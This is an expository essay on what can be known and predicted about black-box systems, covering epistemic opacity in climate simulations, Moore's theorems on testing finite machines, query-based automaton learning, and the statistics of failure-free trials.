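# What can be known and what can be predicted about black-box systems

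## What makes something a black box?

A black box is a system that people deal with only through its inputs and outputs. The name caught on among radar engineers in the Second World War, who mounted amplifiers and filters in black cases, and people now use it for engines, brains, government offices and computer programs. The opposite is a white box, or glass box, whose parts can be inspected, and most real systems fall somewhere between the two. Software testers feed a program inputs and check its outputs in a black-box test, and also read the code in a white-box test.

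Suppose a vending machine gives a free drink on every thousandth coin. Its counter starts at zero, and an inspector who has no key puts in 500 coins. Each coin buys one drink. The inspector's notes are accurate, but they support the false rule that every coin buys exactly one drink. A mechanic who opens the door finds the counter and its setting in a minute. If the counter had started at a random number, the inspector would have had an even chance of getting a free drink from 500 coins, but one free drink would not have shown whether the machine counts coins or gives free drinks at random.

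The weather is open to inspection. The laws that govern moving air, heat and moisture are in textbooks, and anyone can measure the temperature outside. Yet no forecaster can say whether it will rain on a particular day four months from now.

### Four questions

Opening the door shows how the vending machine works but doesn't help explain the wedding, so "is it a black box?" is too coarse a question. It helps to ask four smaller questions, because a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next. Can people look inside? Can they know the facts about what is there? Can they understand why the system behaves as it does, well enough to say what would change if some part of it changed? Can they predict what it will do, precisely enough that someone could check?

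A system can be open to observation and still be only partly known. A meteorologist can measure the air at any chosen spot, but nobody can measure it everywhere at once. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, used a forecasting model with over 900 million grid points around the globe. Even those points were about 9 kilometres apart, so a single rain cloud could fit between them.

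Even a complete record of a system's parts does not by itself explain the system. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes a passage in which the physicist Steven Weinberg imagines a computer able to follow every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have "a mountain of computer tape" but no obvious way to find the water's turbulence or temperature in it. No single molecule has a temperature, and someone would have to bring the right concepts to the tape to get an explanation from it.

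Understanding a system, in turn, may not help us predict what it will do. Anyone who has watched a lottery draw understands the machine, in which a fan tosses numbered balls around until one drops into a tube. That understanding is enough to work out what would happen if someone weighted a ball or removed ten, but not to predict the next number.

People don't have to answer the four questions in order. A commuter who buys a drink every morning can predict what the vending machine will do without seeing inside it or knowing that it has a counter, and is wrong only about once in a thousand coins.

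### Why people call a system a black box

Some systems are black boxes because they are kept secret. A lender may hide its scoring formula from applicants, although the staff who wrote it can read it. Other systems are black boxes only to people who lack a skill, as a published program is to someone who cannot read code. Still others are too complicated for anyone to understand. Humphreys, a philosopher of science, calls a process opaque to a person who does not know everything in it that is relevant to the result. He points out that most computer simulations run through so many steps, so fast, that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them.

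These obstacles are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, and training or a hired expert makes up for missing skill. Neither remedy helps much with complexity, so a law that forces a company to publish a complex program may leave the public understanding it little better than before. One system can also be a black box to different people for different reasons. Software that scores defendants for a court might be kept from the defendant as a trade secret, unreadable to the judge and too large for its own programmers to follow.

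A clerk who copies the score into a file also treats the system that produced it as a black box, because its inner workings are not the clerk's concern. This is the most common reason for treating something as a black box. People ignore such detail on purpose, and they are mostly right to. Ignoring it was standard practice in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby, one of the field's founders, built a theory of the black box on this practice in 1956. Latour (1987) writes in *Science in Action* that when a piece of machinery was too complex to draw, cyberneticians drew a little box instead, about which they needed to know "nothing but its input and output".

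Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, noticed that things also become black boxes without anybody choosing it. In his example, John Whittaker, a computer scientist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in 1985, writes programs that draw the double helix of DNA on the screen of an Eclipse MV/8000 computer. In 1951, James Watson and Francis Crick could not tell whether DNA had two strands or three, or whether its backbone ran along the inside or the outside. In 1980, the engineers building the Eclipse could not get it to run reliably for more than a few seconds. By 1985 these problems had been settled, and Whittaker could rely on both the helix and the computer without having to think about them.

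The glossary of *Pandora's Hope* (Latour, 1999) defines blackboxing as the way scientific and technical work becomes "invisible by its own success". While a machine runs well, its users attend only to its inputs and outputs, so the better a technology works, the more obscure it becomes. Failure makes its parts visible again. Latour describes an overhead projector that nobody in a lecture notices until it breaks down. The people repairing it then see a lens, a bulb and other parts instead of a single object, and each part is itself a small black box that might be at fault.

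Whittaker could have opened these black boxes by reading the biology textbook and the user's manual on the shelf, but reasonably trusted that other people had got the contents right. Such trust is sometimes misplaced. When Watson was trying to fit the building blocks of DNA together, he copied their chemical forms from textbooks, which all agreed. Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer who shared Watson's office, objected that chemists had favoured those forms for years on very little evidence. Donohue was right, and the double helix model was completed only after Watson gave up the textbook forms.

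Whether a system is a black box also depends on who is examining it. Customers who bought the VAX, a computer that competed with the Eclipse, had no wish to see its circuits. Tom West, who led the Eclipse team, got into a building with a friend's help, pulled the circuit boards out of a VAX and worked out from them how complicated and expensive the machine was.

### Models

Many of the systems that people complain about as black boxes are models. A model, defined broadly, is any set of equations, rules or code that takes in some facts about a thing and returns a statement about it. It can be small enough to write on an index card or large enough to fill a data centre.

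A climate model is a simulation. Its equations describe how fast quantities such as temperature and wind change, and a computer steps them forward through time. Researchers often work this way because they cannot solve the equations with pen and paper, "either in principle or perhaps only in practice", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*. An epidemic model moves people between groups, such as the healthy, the infected and the recovered, at rates that the modeller sets. A credit model may simply add up points for income, debts and missed payments and turn the total into a chance of default. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and a computer has adjusted the numbers in the chain by working through many examples. GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network that Vonich and Hakim (2025) tested in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond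 30 Days with Machine Learning*, has 36.7 million such numbers, which its makers fitted to weather records from 1979 to 2015.

When a model is involved, the four questions apply both to the model and to what it describes, and the answers can differ. A credit scorecard that fits on one sheet of paper is a white box by any standard, but the borrower's life over the next five years is not. The weather model GraphCast is nearly the opposite case, because physicists understand the laws of the atmosphere well but have no comparable account of the model's 36.7 million fitted numbers. Whether a model is a black box is therefore a separate question from whether it describes the world accurately.

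### "In principle" and "in practice"

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn "by any means" what the stars are made of, because people could study them only by looking at them. The American Institute of Physics reproduces the passage in *Comte's Bad Prediction*. Within decades astronomers were splitting starlight into its colours and identifying chemical elements from the pattern of lines. The institute recounts that this technique, spectroscopy, let them investigate for the first time what the universe was made of. Comte was right about what people can learn by looking through a telescope, but he assumed without noticing that they would never have another way to study stars, and so he mistook a limit of one method for a limit on all knowledge.

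An in-principle limit is one that more effort would not remove. A practical limit comes from the time, money, data, tools, skill or permission people currently have, any of which might change. Calling a limit in-principle means little without saying what is being held fixed. The table gives an example for each of the things people most often hold fixed.

| Held fixed | Out of reach | What would move the limit |
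| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | A general method for telling whether any given computer program will ever stop | Nothing |
| Physics | What is happening today on a star a hundred light years away | Waiting a hundred years for the light |
| Computing power | Next week's weather, from a model that needs longer than a week to run | A faster machine or a simpler model |
| The human mind | Following every step of a simulation with billions of steps | Nothing, for that exact task; a summary may do instead |
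| The data recorded | Which of two borrowers with identical files will default | Recording more about them |

Waiting, a faster computer or a fuller record would move the limits in three of the five rows, though people may describe all five as impossible "in principle". The limits set by logic and by the human mind would remain, but the latter applies only to people, since the computer running the simulation completes every step. In the borrowers' case, a statistician can prove that no formula will distinguish two identical files. The proof is sound, but it may no longer apply once the files include another column.

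In meteorology, Zhang and colleagues distinguish practical predictability, which is how far ahead people can forecast with realistic errors in the model and in the measurements of today's weather, from intrinsic predictability, which is how far ahead they could forecast if both were nearly perfect. In 2019, the practical limit for day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes was about ten days, up from seven some thirty years earlier. Cutting the error in the starting measurements to a tenth would extend forecasts by as much as five days, which puts the intrinsic limit at roughly two weeks. That limit exists because small errors grow.

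Even a limit with such explicit conditions is open to dispute. Vonich and Hakim used recorded weather from 2020 to adjust the starting values of GraphCast's runs until the runs matched what had happened. The corrected runs kept some skill to at least 33 days, so at least for that model, some starting values carry a forecast far past two weeks. But finding them required knowing the outcome, and whether anybody could find them in time for a real forecast is an open question. Selz, a meteorologist who studies the same limit, questions the model itself, because GraphCast and similar models do not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors and make the weather wrongly appear predictable indefinitely. This does not invalidate the 33-day result, since Vonich and Hakim compared their runs with the recorded weather, but it does make GraphCast a poor tool for finding the atmosphere's own limit.

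A nearly perfect model is a lot to assume. Smith (2006), in *Predictability past predictability present*, grants that one can in principle calculate quite accurately how predictable a purely mathematical system is if the measurement errors are known. Real forecasters never have such a system, only models that are all wrong in some respect, and a figure calculated from a model describes the world only as far as the model fits it.

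Humphreys is more critical of the phrase "in principle" when people use it to claim that something can be done. One philosopher had written that people could, in principle, work out anything in a simulation without a computer, and Humphreys calls such remarks a "philosophical fantasy". On this view, arguments about what is possible in principle can show that some knowledge is permanently out of reach, but they are much weaker evidence that people can have it. A prediction has to arrive before the event, so a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting even if its equations were correct.

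This makes the two kinds of limit hard to tell apart for somebody who must decide today. A mayor deciding tonight whether to evacuate a valley must rely on the current forecast, whether a better one is impossible or would take ten years and a new satellite. The difference matters a great deal, however, to a minister deciding whether to pay for the satellite.

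## Can a system be open to inspection and still beyond understanding?

HadCM3, a climate model from Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, simulates the atmosphere and the ocean. In one study, it projected an average sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. The scientists who run it know its equations, can read its code and can print the numbers it calculates along the way. But the model moves forward half an hour at a time, so simulating those 110 years takes nearly two million steps, each covering the whole globe. The scientists may therefore still be unable to explain why the result was 0.44 metres and not 0.32.

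Philosophers call this difficulty opacity, and most of them start from Humphreys's definition, in which a process is opaque to a person who does not know, at a given time, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". This kind of opacity can go away as the person learns more. For example, a new member of the HadCM3 team might know little about the ocean half in January and a good deal by June. Humphreys therefore adds a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases in which a person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. He thinks computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings.

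Doboszewski and Elder (2026) note in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that Jenna Burrell's 2016 study of machine learning traced opacity to secrecy, lack of skill and complexity. HadCM3 is a good test case because its team has full access to the code and can read it, which leaves only complexity as a source of opacity for them.

### Which elements matter?

A climate run can be described as a single computation that solves some equations, as a series of computations that each give the state of the climate on some date, or as a huge number of additions and multiplications. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) argues that Humphreys's account of opacity faces a problem whichever description he picks. If the elements are large, such as the state of the model's climate at the end of each decade, they clearly matter, but there are only eleven of them and the scientists look at every one,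 so the run is not opaque. If the elements are single additions, nobody could know them all, but it is hard to see why anybody would need to. Humphreys himself accepts that leaving out detail can improve understanding, and he compares simulations to scientific instruments, which people often use without knowing much about how they work.

Beisbart rejects letting each person decide which elements are relevant, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who lost interest in it. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) offers a less arbitrary standard. An element is relevant if a person can cite it to explain the system's output or another element, and the right elements depend on the person's job. In a bank that uses a computer to score loan applicants, a teller has to know which field takes the applicant's income, while the engineer who maintains the system has to know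 about the variables that turn the income into a risk score. This answers Beisbart's objection, because a person's job, rather than their interest, determines what they need to explain. But it also weakens Humphreys's general claim, because a teller may be able to know every element relevant to the job.

### Checking by hand

Single additions matter because one of them might be wrong. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) repairs the definition by rewriting it in terms of checking. It treats a run as an argument. The starting values and the equations are the premises, the sea-level figure is the conclusion, and the computer's steps justify the conclusion. The run is opaque to people who do not have access to all of these steps and cannot survey them, that is, check them against the rules. People may lack access because the computer discards its intermediate numbers. Even someone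 who had all the numbers on paper might be unable to survey them, because reading them could take longer than a lifetime. Very small programs avoid both problems. Someone who knows how a computer's circuits work could justify every step of a program that only prints "hello world".

Beisbart grants that this avoids his dilemma. The whole run is too much to check by hand, however finely anyone divides it.

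The idea of surveying comes from a dispute in mathematics. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a list of more than a thousand small arrangements of regions. If some map needed five colours, the smallest such map would contain at least one arrangement on the list. But every arrangement on the list is "reducible", which means that a smallest five-colour map cannot contain it, so no map needs five colours. A mathematician can follow that reasoning quickly, but Appel and Haken needed a computer to show that each arrangement is reducible.

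In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians could not survey this proof, since nobody could do the computer's share by hand in a reasonable time. Paul Teller replied a year later that Appel and Haken had surveyed every arrangement, using a computer to do it. They disagree about whether the mathematicians or the computer did the surveying. The proof has a finite number of steps, so a person could in principle work through it by hand, but in practice they would need a computer. The same is true of HadCM3's two million steps.

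The obstacle here is a program's length, not its speed, although Humphreys often mentions speed. Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, but anyone can read the record afterwards. Checking a long enough program line by line would take more than a lifetime, however slowly the computer ran it.

Beisbart complains that the repaired definition only renames an old problem. Modellers have known for decades that they cannot check their programs by hand, so they test them on cases whose answers they already know. Durán and Formanek would not object to this method, since they argue that a reliable process can justify trust in a result whose steps nobody has surveyed.

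### Knowing every step

Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a run and has confirmed that each one is correct. She knows that a certain quantity rose above 1 at a certain step, and that one step earlier it was above 0.8 and two other quantities were above 0.1. She may still not realise that the quantity passed 1 *because* of those earlier values. She also cannot tell from her records alone what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong, since the records cover only what did happen.

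Susan lacks understanding, which Beisbart makes central to his own definition of opacity. He calls a method opaque to the degree that average scientists who have set it up and just applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise.

By this standard, *knowing* why HadCM3 gives 0.44 metres is not very hard. Scientists can explain that the model's climate started in a certain state, that its air and water changed according to certain equations, and that the program solved those equations accurately enough. Explaining the figure through the electrons in the computer's chips, or through all the arithmetic, would be hopeless. *Understanding* the figure is much harder. A scientist who understood it could say how it would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have to be different for the model to give 0.32 metres. Nobody can work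 this out on paper, because the equations have no exact solution.

Scientists can change the clouds and run the model again, and they often do, but they may still be unable to explain the result. In a study that Beisbart quotes, Collins and colleagues reran their climate simulations in 2007 with altered settings and found only small changes in global temperature and in how efficiently the ocean took up heat. They wrote that the next stage of the work would be to understand why. Beisbart's own answer is that reruns take too much computing time. According to his sources, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours on one processor to simulate a month, or 220 days for the period from 1990 to 2100. This is not a very good answer, since it makes opacity depend on how fast computers are.

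Astronomers have a similar problem with Sagittarius A*, the giant black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The team behind the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, compared simulations of the hot gas around it with eleven observed facts. None of the team's standard models fitted all eleven. Six exploratory models did at first, but each failed on at least one when the team ran them for longer. Doboszewski and Elder call these simulations opaque because scientists cannot confidently say which features of a model account for its successes and failures. This kind of opacity need not depend on the number of steps in a simulation.

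They also distinguish it from ignoring detail on purpose, and credit a 2023 paper by Meskhidze for this distinction. The scientists studying Sagittarius A* want the details and have looked for them. Better observations or a better theory of the gas might supply what is missing, so this is a practical limit.

### What better methods can fix

Programmers may be partly to blame for the opacity of simulations. Julian Newman argues in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* that this opacity comes from modellers who have not learned good software engineering, and whose programs become harder to maintain as a result, rather than from the limits of the human mind.

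Climate models give him some support. Teams build them by adding components for clouds, sea ice or vegetation to older code, and when the parts do not fit together they add kludges, which are patches that make the program work but have no principled basis. Creel describes how kludges can leave even competent programmers unsure what algorithm, or set of rules, their program follows. She distinguishes knowing the algorithm from knowing how the code carries it out and from knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. People can know one without knowing the others. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation through two standard software packages. They knew what the packages were meant to calculate, but they had to compare the results to find coding errors that their whole field had missed. Even flawless code can go wrong in a single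 run, as when cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of high-altitude balloon telescopes and corrupt the data. With a small neural network, by contrast, a patient person could trace every number and still not know why the network sorts pictures as it does.

Newman's remedy would remove many kludges and some of the errors, but it would not shorten a process of two million steps. Durán and Formanek add that good engineering also hides detail, because programmers routinely build software so that people working on one part need not see inside the others. Even a well-written program can be hard to understand. Beisbart mentions the Game of Life, in which the squares of a grid switch on or off according to how many neighbours are on. The rules are short and contain no kludges, but people find it very difficult to understand how its patterns come about.

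Sometimes a scientist can get rid of opacity by changing the problem. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees and that scientists' methods can lower it. His example is a pendulum of length *L*, whose angle θ from the vertical obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where *g* is the strength of gravity. No simple formula solves this equation for swings of every size, so scientists have a computer move the pendulum forward moment by moment. When the swings are small, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. At ten degrees the two differ by about half a per cent. Replacing one with the other gives an equation that a student can solve:

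θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t),

where θ₀ is the angle at which the pendulum starts. This formula gives the understanding that Susan lacked. Anyone who can read it can tell that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, without running anything.

San Pedro considers the objection that the formula has replaced the simulation without making it transparent. He also concedes that some of the opacity may have moved into the expert's knowledge of when the shortcut is safe to use. The larger difficulty is that most complex systems have no such shortcut. Scientists can simplify parts of a climate model, but nobody has a formula that gives the sea-level rise it projects.

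### What would have to change?

Several writers describe some kind of opacity as impossible to remove. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opaque systems that people could understand in principle but not in practice from those that no human is in a position to understand. The second group includes systems whose underlying laws "may not (yet) be known" and systems that rewrite their own programs while running, so that nobody can be sure afterwards what code was in use. Neither kind belongs there, because somebody may still discover the laws, as the word "yet" allows, and engineers could have a self-rewriting program save a copy of each version. Ruling out the discovery of the laws would repeat Comte's mistake about the stars. A better candidate from Wood and Rebera is systems with many connected layers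 whose meaning humans cannot fully identify, but research on neural networks will have to settle whether they fit that description.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge of the system. If a bank rejects a credit card application without giving a reason, the opacity is "shallow" when the bank could find out the reason, and "standard" when even the bank's own experts cannot explain the decision. Opacity is "deep" when even perfect experts could not know what a system might do. Müller's example is a collection of personal data that its owner believes to be anonymous. Someone may later invent a method that identifies individuals in the data, or combine it with another collection that reveals who they are. Even experts with all present knowledge could not list the methods that people have not yet invented. This limit concerns what people may do with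 data in future, rather than why a system produced a given result.

Deep opacity is less absolute than it sounds, because Müller himself describes a way to protect people against methods that do not exist yet. Before answering a sensitive question, each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads tell the truth, and those who get tails answer yes or no at random. Suppose that 40 per cent of a large group answer yes. About 25 points come from the random answers and the other 15 from the truthful half, so the true share of people whose answer is yes is about 30 per cent. A researcher learns the overall figure, but a single yes proves little about the person who gave it. No later method can recover the truth from that answer alone with certainty, because the data never showed which answers were truthful.

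Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from anyone's limitations and would remain if those limitations were overcome. A cosmic ray could cause opacity of this kind. If it flips a bit during a climate simulation and the computer keeps no record of the flip, no mind, however powerful, could work out what went wrong from the data that remain. Running the program again would not help, since the fault would not recur. This limit holds in principle, but only relative to the data recorded, and hardware that detected and logged the flip would have removed it.

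The opacity that does come from people raises the question of what Humphreys means by "impossible, given the nature of" a person. Durán and Formanek consider several readings. They reject logical impossibility, because there is no contradiction in the idea of a person who knows every step of a run. An appeal to essences would not settle much, because philosophers have argued since Aristotle about what belongs to a thing's essence, and an appeal to physics would depend on which physical theory one chose. They conclude that he means impossible for human beings with finite time, space and minds. Zednik calls the impossibility practical and includes limits on money and computing power. He infers that new tools for explaining AI systems could make less of this impossible by using those resources more efficiently. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities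 of LLMs*, adds a time limit, calling a process opaque if the person responsible cannot survey its steps in time. He leaves open whether the physical world prevents this or only the cost of doing better.

Zednik's reading fits Humphreys's wording badly, because money, computing power and deadlines are not part of anyone's nature. Humphreys says, in a 2011 remark quoted by Durán and Formanek, that humans cannot even in principle have unlimited memory or calculate at unlimited speed. If he means these limits, he is right about following every step. The limits of the human mind make it impossible in principle for an unaided person to do this for a run as large as HadCM3's.

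This does not mean that people can never understand the result. Susan followed every step without understanding, and a student who knows the pendulum formula understands without following any of the computer's steps. It is not known whether a comparable summary could explain why HadCM3 gives 0.44 metres, and that cannot be settled by counting steps. Beisbart deliberately defines opacity as difficulty, because defining it as impossibility would rule out overcoming it.

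## How much can tests from the outside reveal?

Unlike the HadCM3 team, which can read every line of its model, someone testing a sealed machine sees only what goes in and what comes out, even though the machine may be quite simple. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby traces this problem to electrical engineering and gives the example of a secret, sealed bomb-sight that had become defective. Someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. A doctor who tries to work out from a patient's speech what a brain injury has damaged faces much the same problem, as does a child learning to use a door handle.

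### Keeping a record

Ashby's tester starts with a protocol, a timed list of inputs and outputs. For a box that has fallen from a flying saucer, it might record that the box hummed steadily at 11.18, that the note rose by an octave when the tester pushed a switch at 11.19, and that the box grew 20 degrees hotter when the tester accidentally pressed another button at 11.20. When nobody knows anything about a box, choosing the inputs by throwing a die is as defensible as any other method. The protocol already contains everything the tester can learn from these inputs and outputs, so the rest of the work is rearranging it.

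The tester rearranges the record of inputs and readings to look for a single-valued rule, in which the same input and the same reading always lead to the same next reading. Ashby's example is a box with a lever that has two positions, α and β, and a dial that can show f, g, h or j. After seventeen readings, the tester can fill in almost the whole table of next readings for each combination of lever position and current reading.

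| Dial shows now | f | g | h | j |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next reading, lever at α | f | j | j | f |
| Next reading, lever at β | h | not seen | h | f |

No cell has two competing answers, so the tester can use the table to predict the box. One cell is empty because the dial showed g only once, at the start, and nothing the tester did afterwards brought it back. Ashby calls such a state inaccessible. The extreme case is an enemy mine that explodes during the investigation. A psychologist whose rat has learned a maze has a milder version of the problem and can start again with a new rat, but this works only if the new rat is enough like the old one.

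Sometimes the cells do conflict. The tester can then give up on exact prediction and check whether averages are stable, or look for a factor missing from the record. For example, a reaction may seem to vary unpredictably from day to day until the chemist starts recording traces of chloride.

A record of the past can also make up for a part that the tester cannot see. Ashby describes a visitor who watches a friend's dog run to a corner and cringe as a car goes by. The visitor can't explain this until the friend says that a car ran the dog over six months ago. An observer who could see the relevant state of the dog's brain today would not need that story. Ashby concludes that "memory" depends partly on what the observer can see, since people use past events to make up for a variable hidden from them. The vending machine with the free drinks works the same way. A mechanic can predict the free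 drink by reading the counter, and a customer who has counted every coin since the machine was new can predict it equally well, though one who arrives in the middle of the count can't.

### Same behaviour, different insides

Even a complete table with no conflicts does not show what the box is made of. Ashby compares a heavy wheel, turned through a spring and dragging in a trough of liquid, with an electrical circuit. If an engineer chooses the circuit's components to match the wheel, spring and liquid, the two devices turn any series of inputs into the same series of outputs. If only the inputs and outputs were visible, nobody could tell the devices apart, however many tests they ran. Ashby also cites Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who showed that an unlimited number of different switching networks can produce any given behaviour.

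Testing therefore identifies a machine only "up to an isomorphism", in Ashby's phrase. Two machines are isomorphic if relabelling the states and inputs of one turns its table into the other's.

Even this result depends on Ashby's assumption, at this stage, that the dials show everything relevant about the box's state. When some of the state is hidden, machines with the same behaviour need not be isomorphic. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives a small example. One machine has two states, never moves between them, and outputs 0 in both. Another has a single state and outputs 0. No test could distinguish them, but they are not isomorphic because they have different numbers of states. Unlimited testing can determine the *smallest* machine with a given behaviour, which Calude and colleagues prove is unique up to isomorphism.

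This hardly matters for prediction. Engineers have long built electrical circuits to find out how a mechanical system would behave, because the two are interchangeable from the outside. But it matters a lot for repair. Two bomb-sights might fail in exactly the same way, one because of a loose wire and the other because of a ruined gear, and only the first would be cheap to fix. An engineer who had repaired others of the same model could make a good guess, but the guess would depend on having seen inside them.

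### What a finite test leaves open

In the same year as Ashby's book, the American mathematician Edward Moore proved two theorems about what an experimenter can learn from a finite number of tests. The theorems apply to deterministic machines with a finite number of internal states.

In the first theorem, the experimenter has the machine's full plans and wants to know only which state it was in when the experiment began. Moore showed that for some machines, no experiment on a single copy can determine the starting state, even though for any two states, some test can tell them apart. *Undecidability everywhere?* shows why with a machine that has three states and three buttons, both numbered 1 to 3. When a button is pressed, the machine outputs 1 if it was in the state with that number and 0 otherwise. It then moves to the state with that number, whichever state it was in before.

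Suppose the experimenter presses button 1 and gets a 0. The machine was in state 2 or state 3, but it is now in state 1 either way, and no later test can show which of the two it started in. Pressing a different button first only changes which pair of states the experimenter can't tell apart. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics, because learning one thing about the starting state makes it impossible to learn another.

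The theorem only limits what an experimenter can learn about the starting state of a single copy. With two copies in the same starting state, the experimenter could press button 1 on one and button 2 on the other and work out what that state was. Even with one copy, a single press shows which state the machine is in now, although it may destroy the evidence about the past. The experimenter can then predict everything the machine does. Moore proved more generally that if a known machine has *n* states and tests can separate every pair, some experiment of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 inputs is enough to determine its final state.

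Moore's second theorem sets a more serious limit, which holds even if the experimenter has extra copies of the machine. If the experimenter doesn't have the machine's plans, then whatever finite set of tests they run, some other machine would have given all the same answers but would behave differently on a further test.

The proof constructs the other machine. If the longest test used 500 inputs, we can add a counter to the original machine so that the new one behaves identically for 500 inputs and does something else on the 501st. The new machine is still finite, and the experiment cannot have ruled it out. The vending machine's inspector, who stopped after 500 coins, tested a machine of this kind. Engineering students meet the same problem in MIT OpenCourseWare material, where they imagine spending an hour with an unknown device that has two buttons and a light. During that hour, one button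 always turns the light on and the other always turns it off. The students can draw a diagram that fits everything they saw, but a device whose light jams after ten thousand presses would also fit those observations.

Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, points out that tests can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has at most that many. If the vending machine gives its first free drink at the thousandth coin, it must have at least a thousand internal states, because with fewer it would have started repeating itself earlier. It could also have a million. Fields adds that the theorem allows scientists to propose a model and test it further, but not to conclude from the tests alone that the model is complete.

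### When the tester knows the machine's size

Moore's second machine always needs extra states to hold its counter. If the tester knows that the machine being tested has too few states for this, the theorem no longer applies.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, *r* − 1 inputs are enough to distinguish any two states of a machine with *r* states that all differ in behaviour. Two candidate machines with at most *n* states each can be treated as a single machine with at most 2*n* states, so if the candidates behave differently, some test of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs will show it. A tester who knows that a machine has at most *n* states, and who can reset it, can therefore learn how it will respond to any inputs by trying every possible series of 2*n* − 1 inputs. For the vending machine, whose only input is a coin, an inspector who knew that it had at most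 a thousand states would need 1,999 coins.

The bound has to come from somewhere other than the tests, such as a parts list or a look inside. It also has to be small. A chip with only 100 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰ different states, so knowing its memory size doesn't help much.

Even a machine with very few internal states can take too long to work out by testing it from the outside. A lock whose code is *n* symbols long, with *k* choices for each symbol, has *kⁿ* possible codes, and a failed try shows only that one code is wrong. A four-digit lock could need up to 10,000 tries, or about fourteen hours at five seconds each. A twenty-digit lock could need up to 10²⁰ tries, which would take more than three thousand years at a billion tries a second. Yet the longer lock needs only 22 internal states: one for each number of correct digits so far, from none to twenty, and one for when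 a wrong digit has been entered. The limit is practical, since trying every code would eventually open the lock.

A learner can find out much more about a machine with help from a teacher who knows it. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gives a method for identifying a finite machine in this way. The learner can ask what the machine does with a given series of inputs, which is an ordinary test. The learner can also present a complete guess at the machine's diagram, and the teacher either accepts it or supplies a counterexample, a series of inputs on which the guess is wrong.

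The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* work through an example that can be pictured as a machine with two buttons, *a* and *b*, and a light. The light is on when the number of *b* presses so far, divided by 4, leaves a remainder of 3.

1. The learner begins by guessing a machine with one state, whose light never comes on. The teacher replies with *bbb*, which turns it on.
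2. The learner works out that pressing *b* once must change the machine's state, because two further presses then light the lamp, and two presses from the start do not. The new guess has two states, but its light still never comes on, and the teacher gives *bbb* again.
3. The learner now separates the state after two presses from the earlier ones, since one more press lights the lamp. Ordinary tests show that the state after three presses is different again.
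4. The learner presents a diagram with four states in a ring, and the teacher accepts it.

Each counterexample forces the learner to add at least one state, so a machine that needs *m* states takes at most *m* guesses. If the machine has *s* possible inputs and the longest counterexample has length *n*, the learner also needs at most about *m*²(1 + *s*) + *m* log₂ *n* ordinary tests. For the twenty-digit lock, that is about 5,400 tests instead of 10²⁰.

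The learner needs fewer tests almost entirely because of the teacher. When the learner guesses that the lock never opens, the only possible counterexample is a series of digits that opens it, so the teacher has to reveal the code. A sealed box has no such teacher. Angluin considered replacing the teacher with random examples, which give the learner a model that is probably right about most inputs of the kind sampled. Random digits would almost never open the lock, so this learner would conclude that it never opens. Its model would be right about nearly every code but would not reveal the one that works.

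### How much does a clean record prove?

Most testers don't need to identify a machine. They want to know how often it will fail, and for that there is a simple piece of arithmetic. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For example, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. To claim a rate below one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

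This does not contradict Moore, because the calculation, unlike his theorem, assumes that the trials are independent and that the chance of failure is the same each time. A machine with a counter breaks that assumption. If it worked for 500 coins and then jammed for ever, it would pass a test of 500 coins, and the formula would give a failure rate below 0.6 per cent.

The trials must also resemble real use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and fully activated the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would only have made the false result look more certain. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment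 on board.

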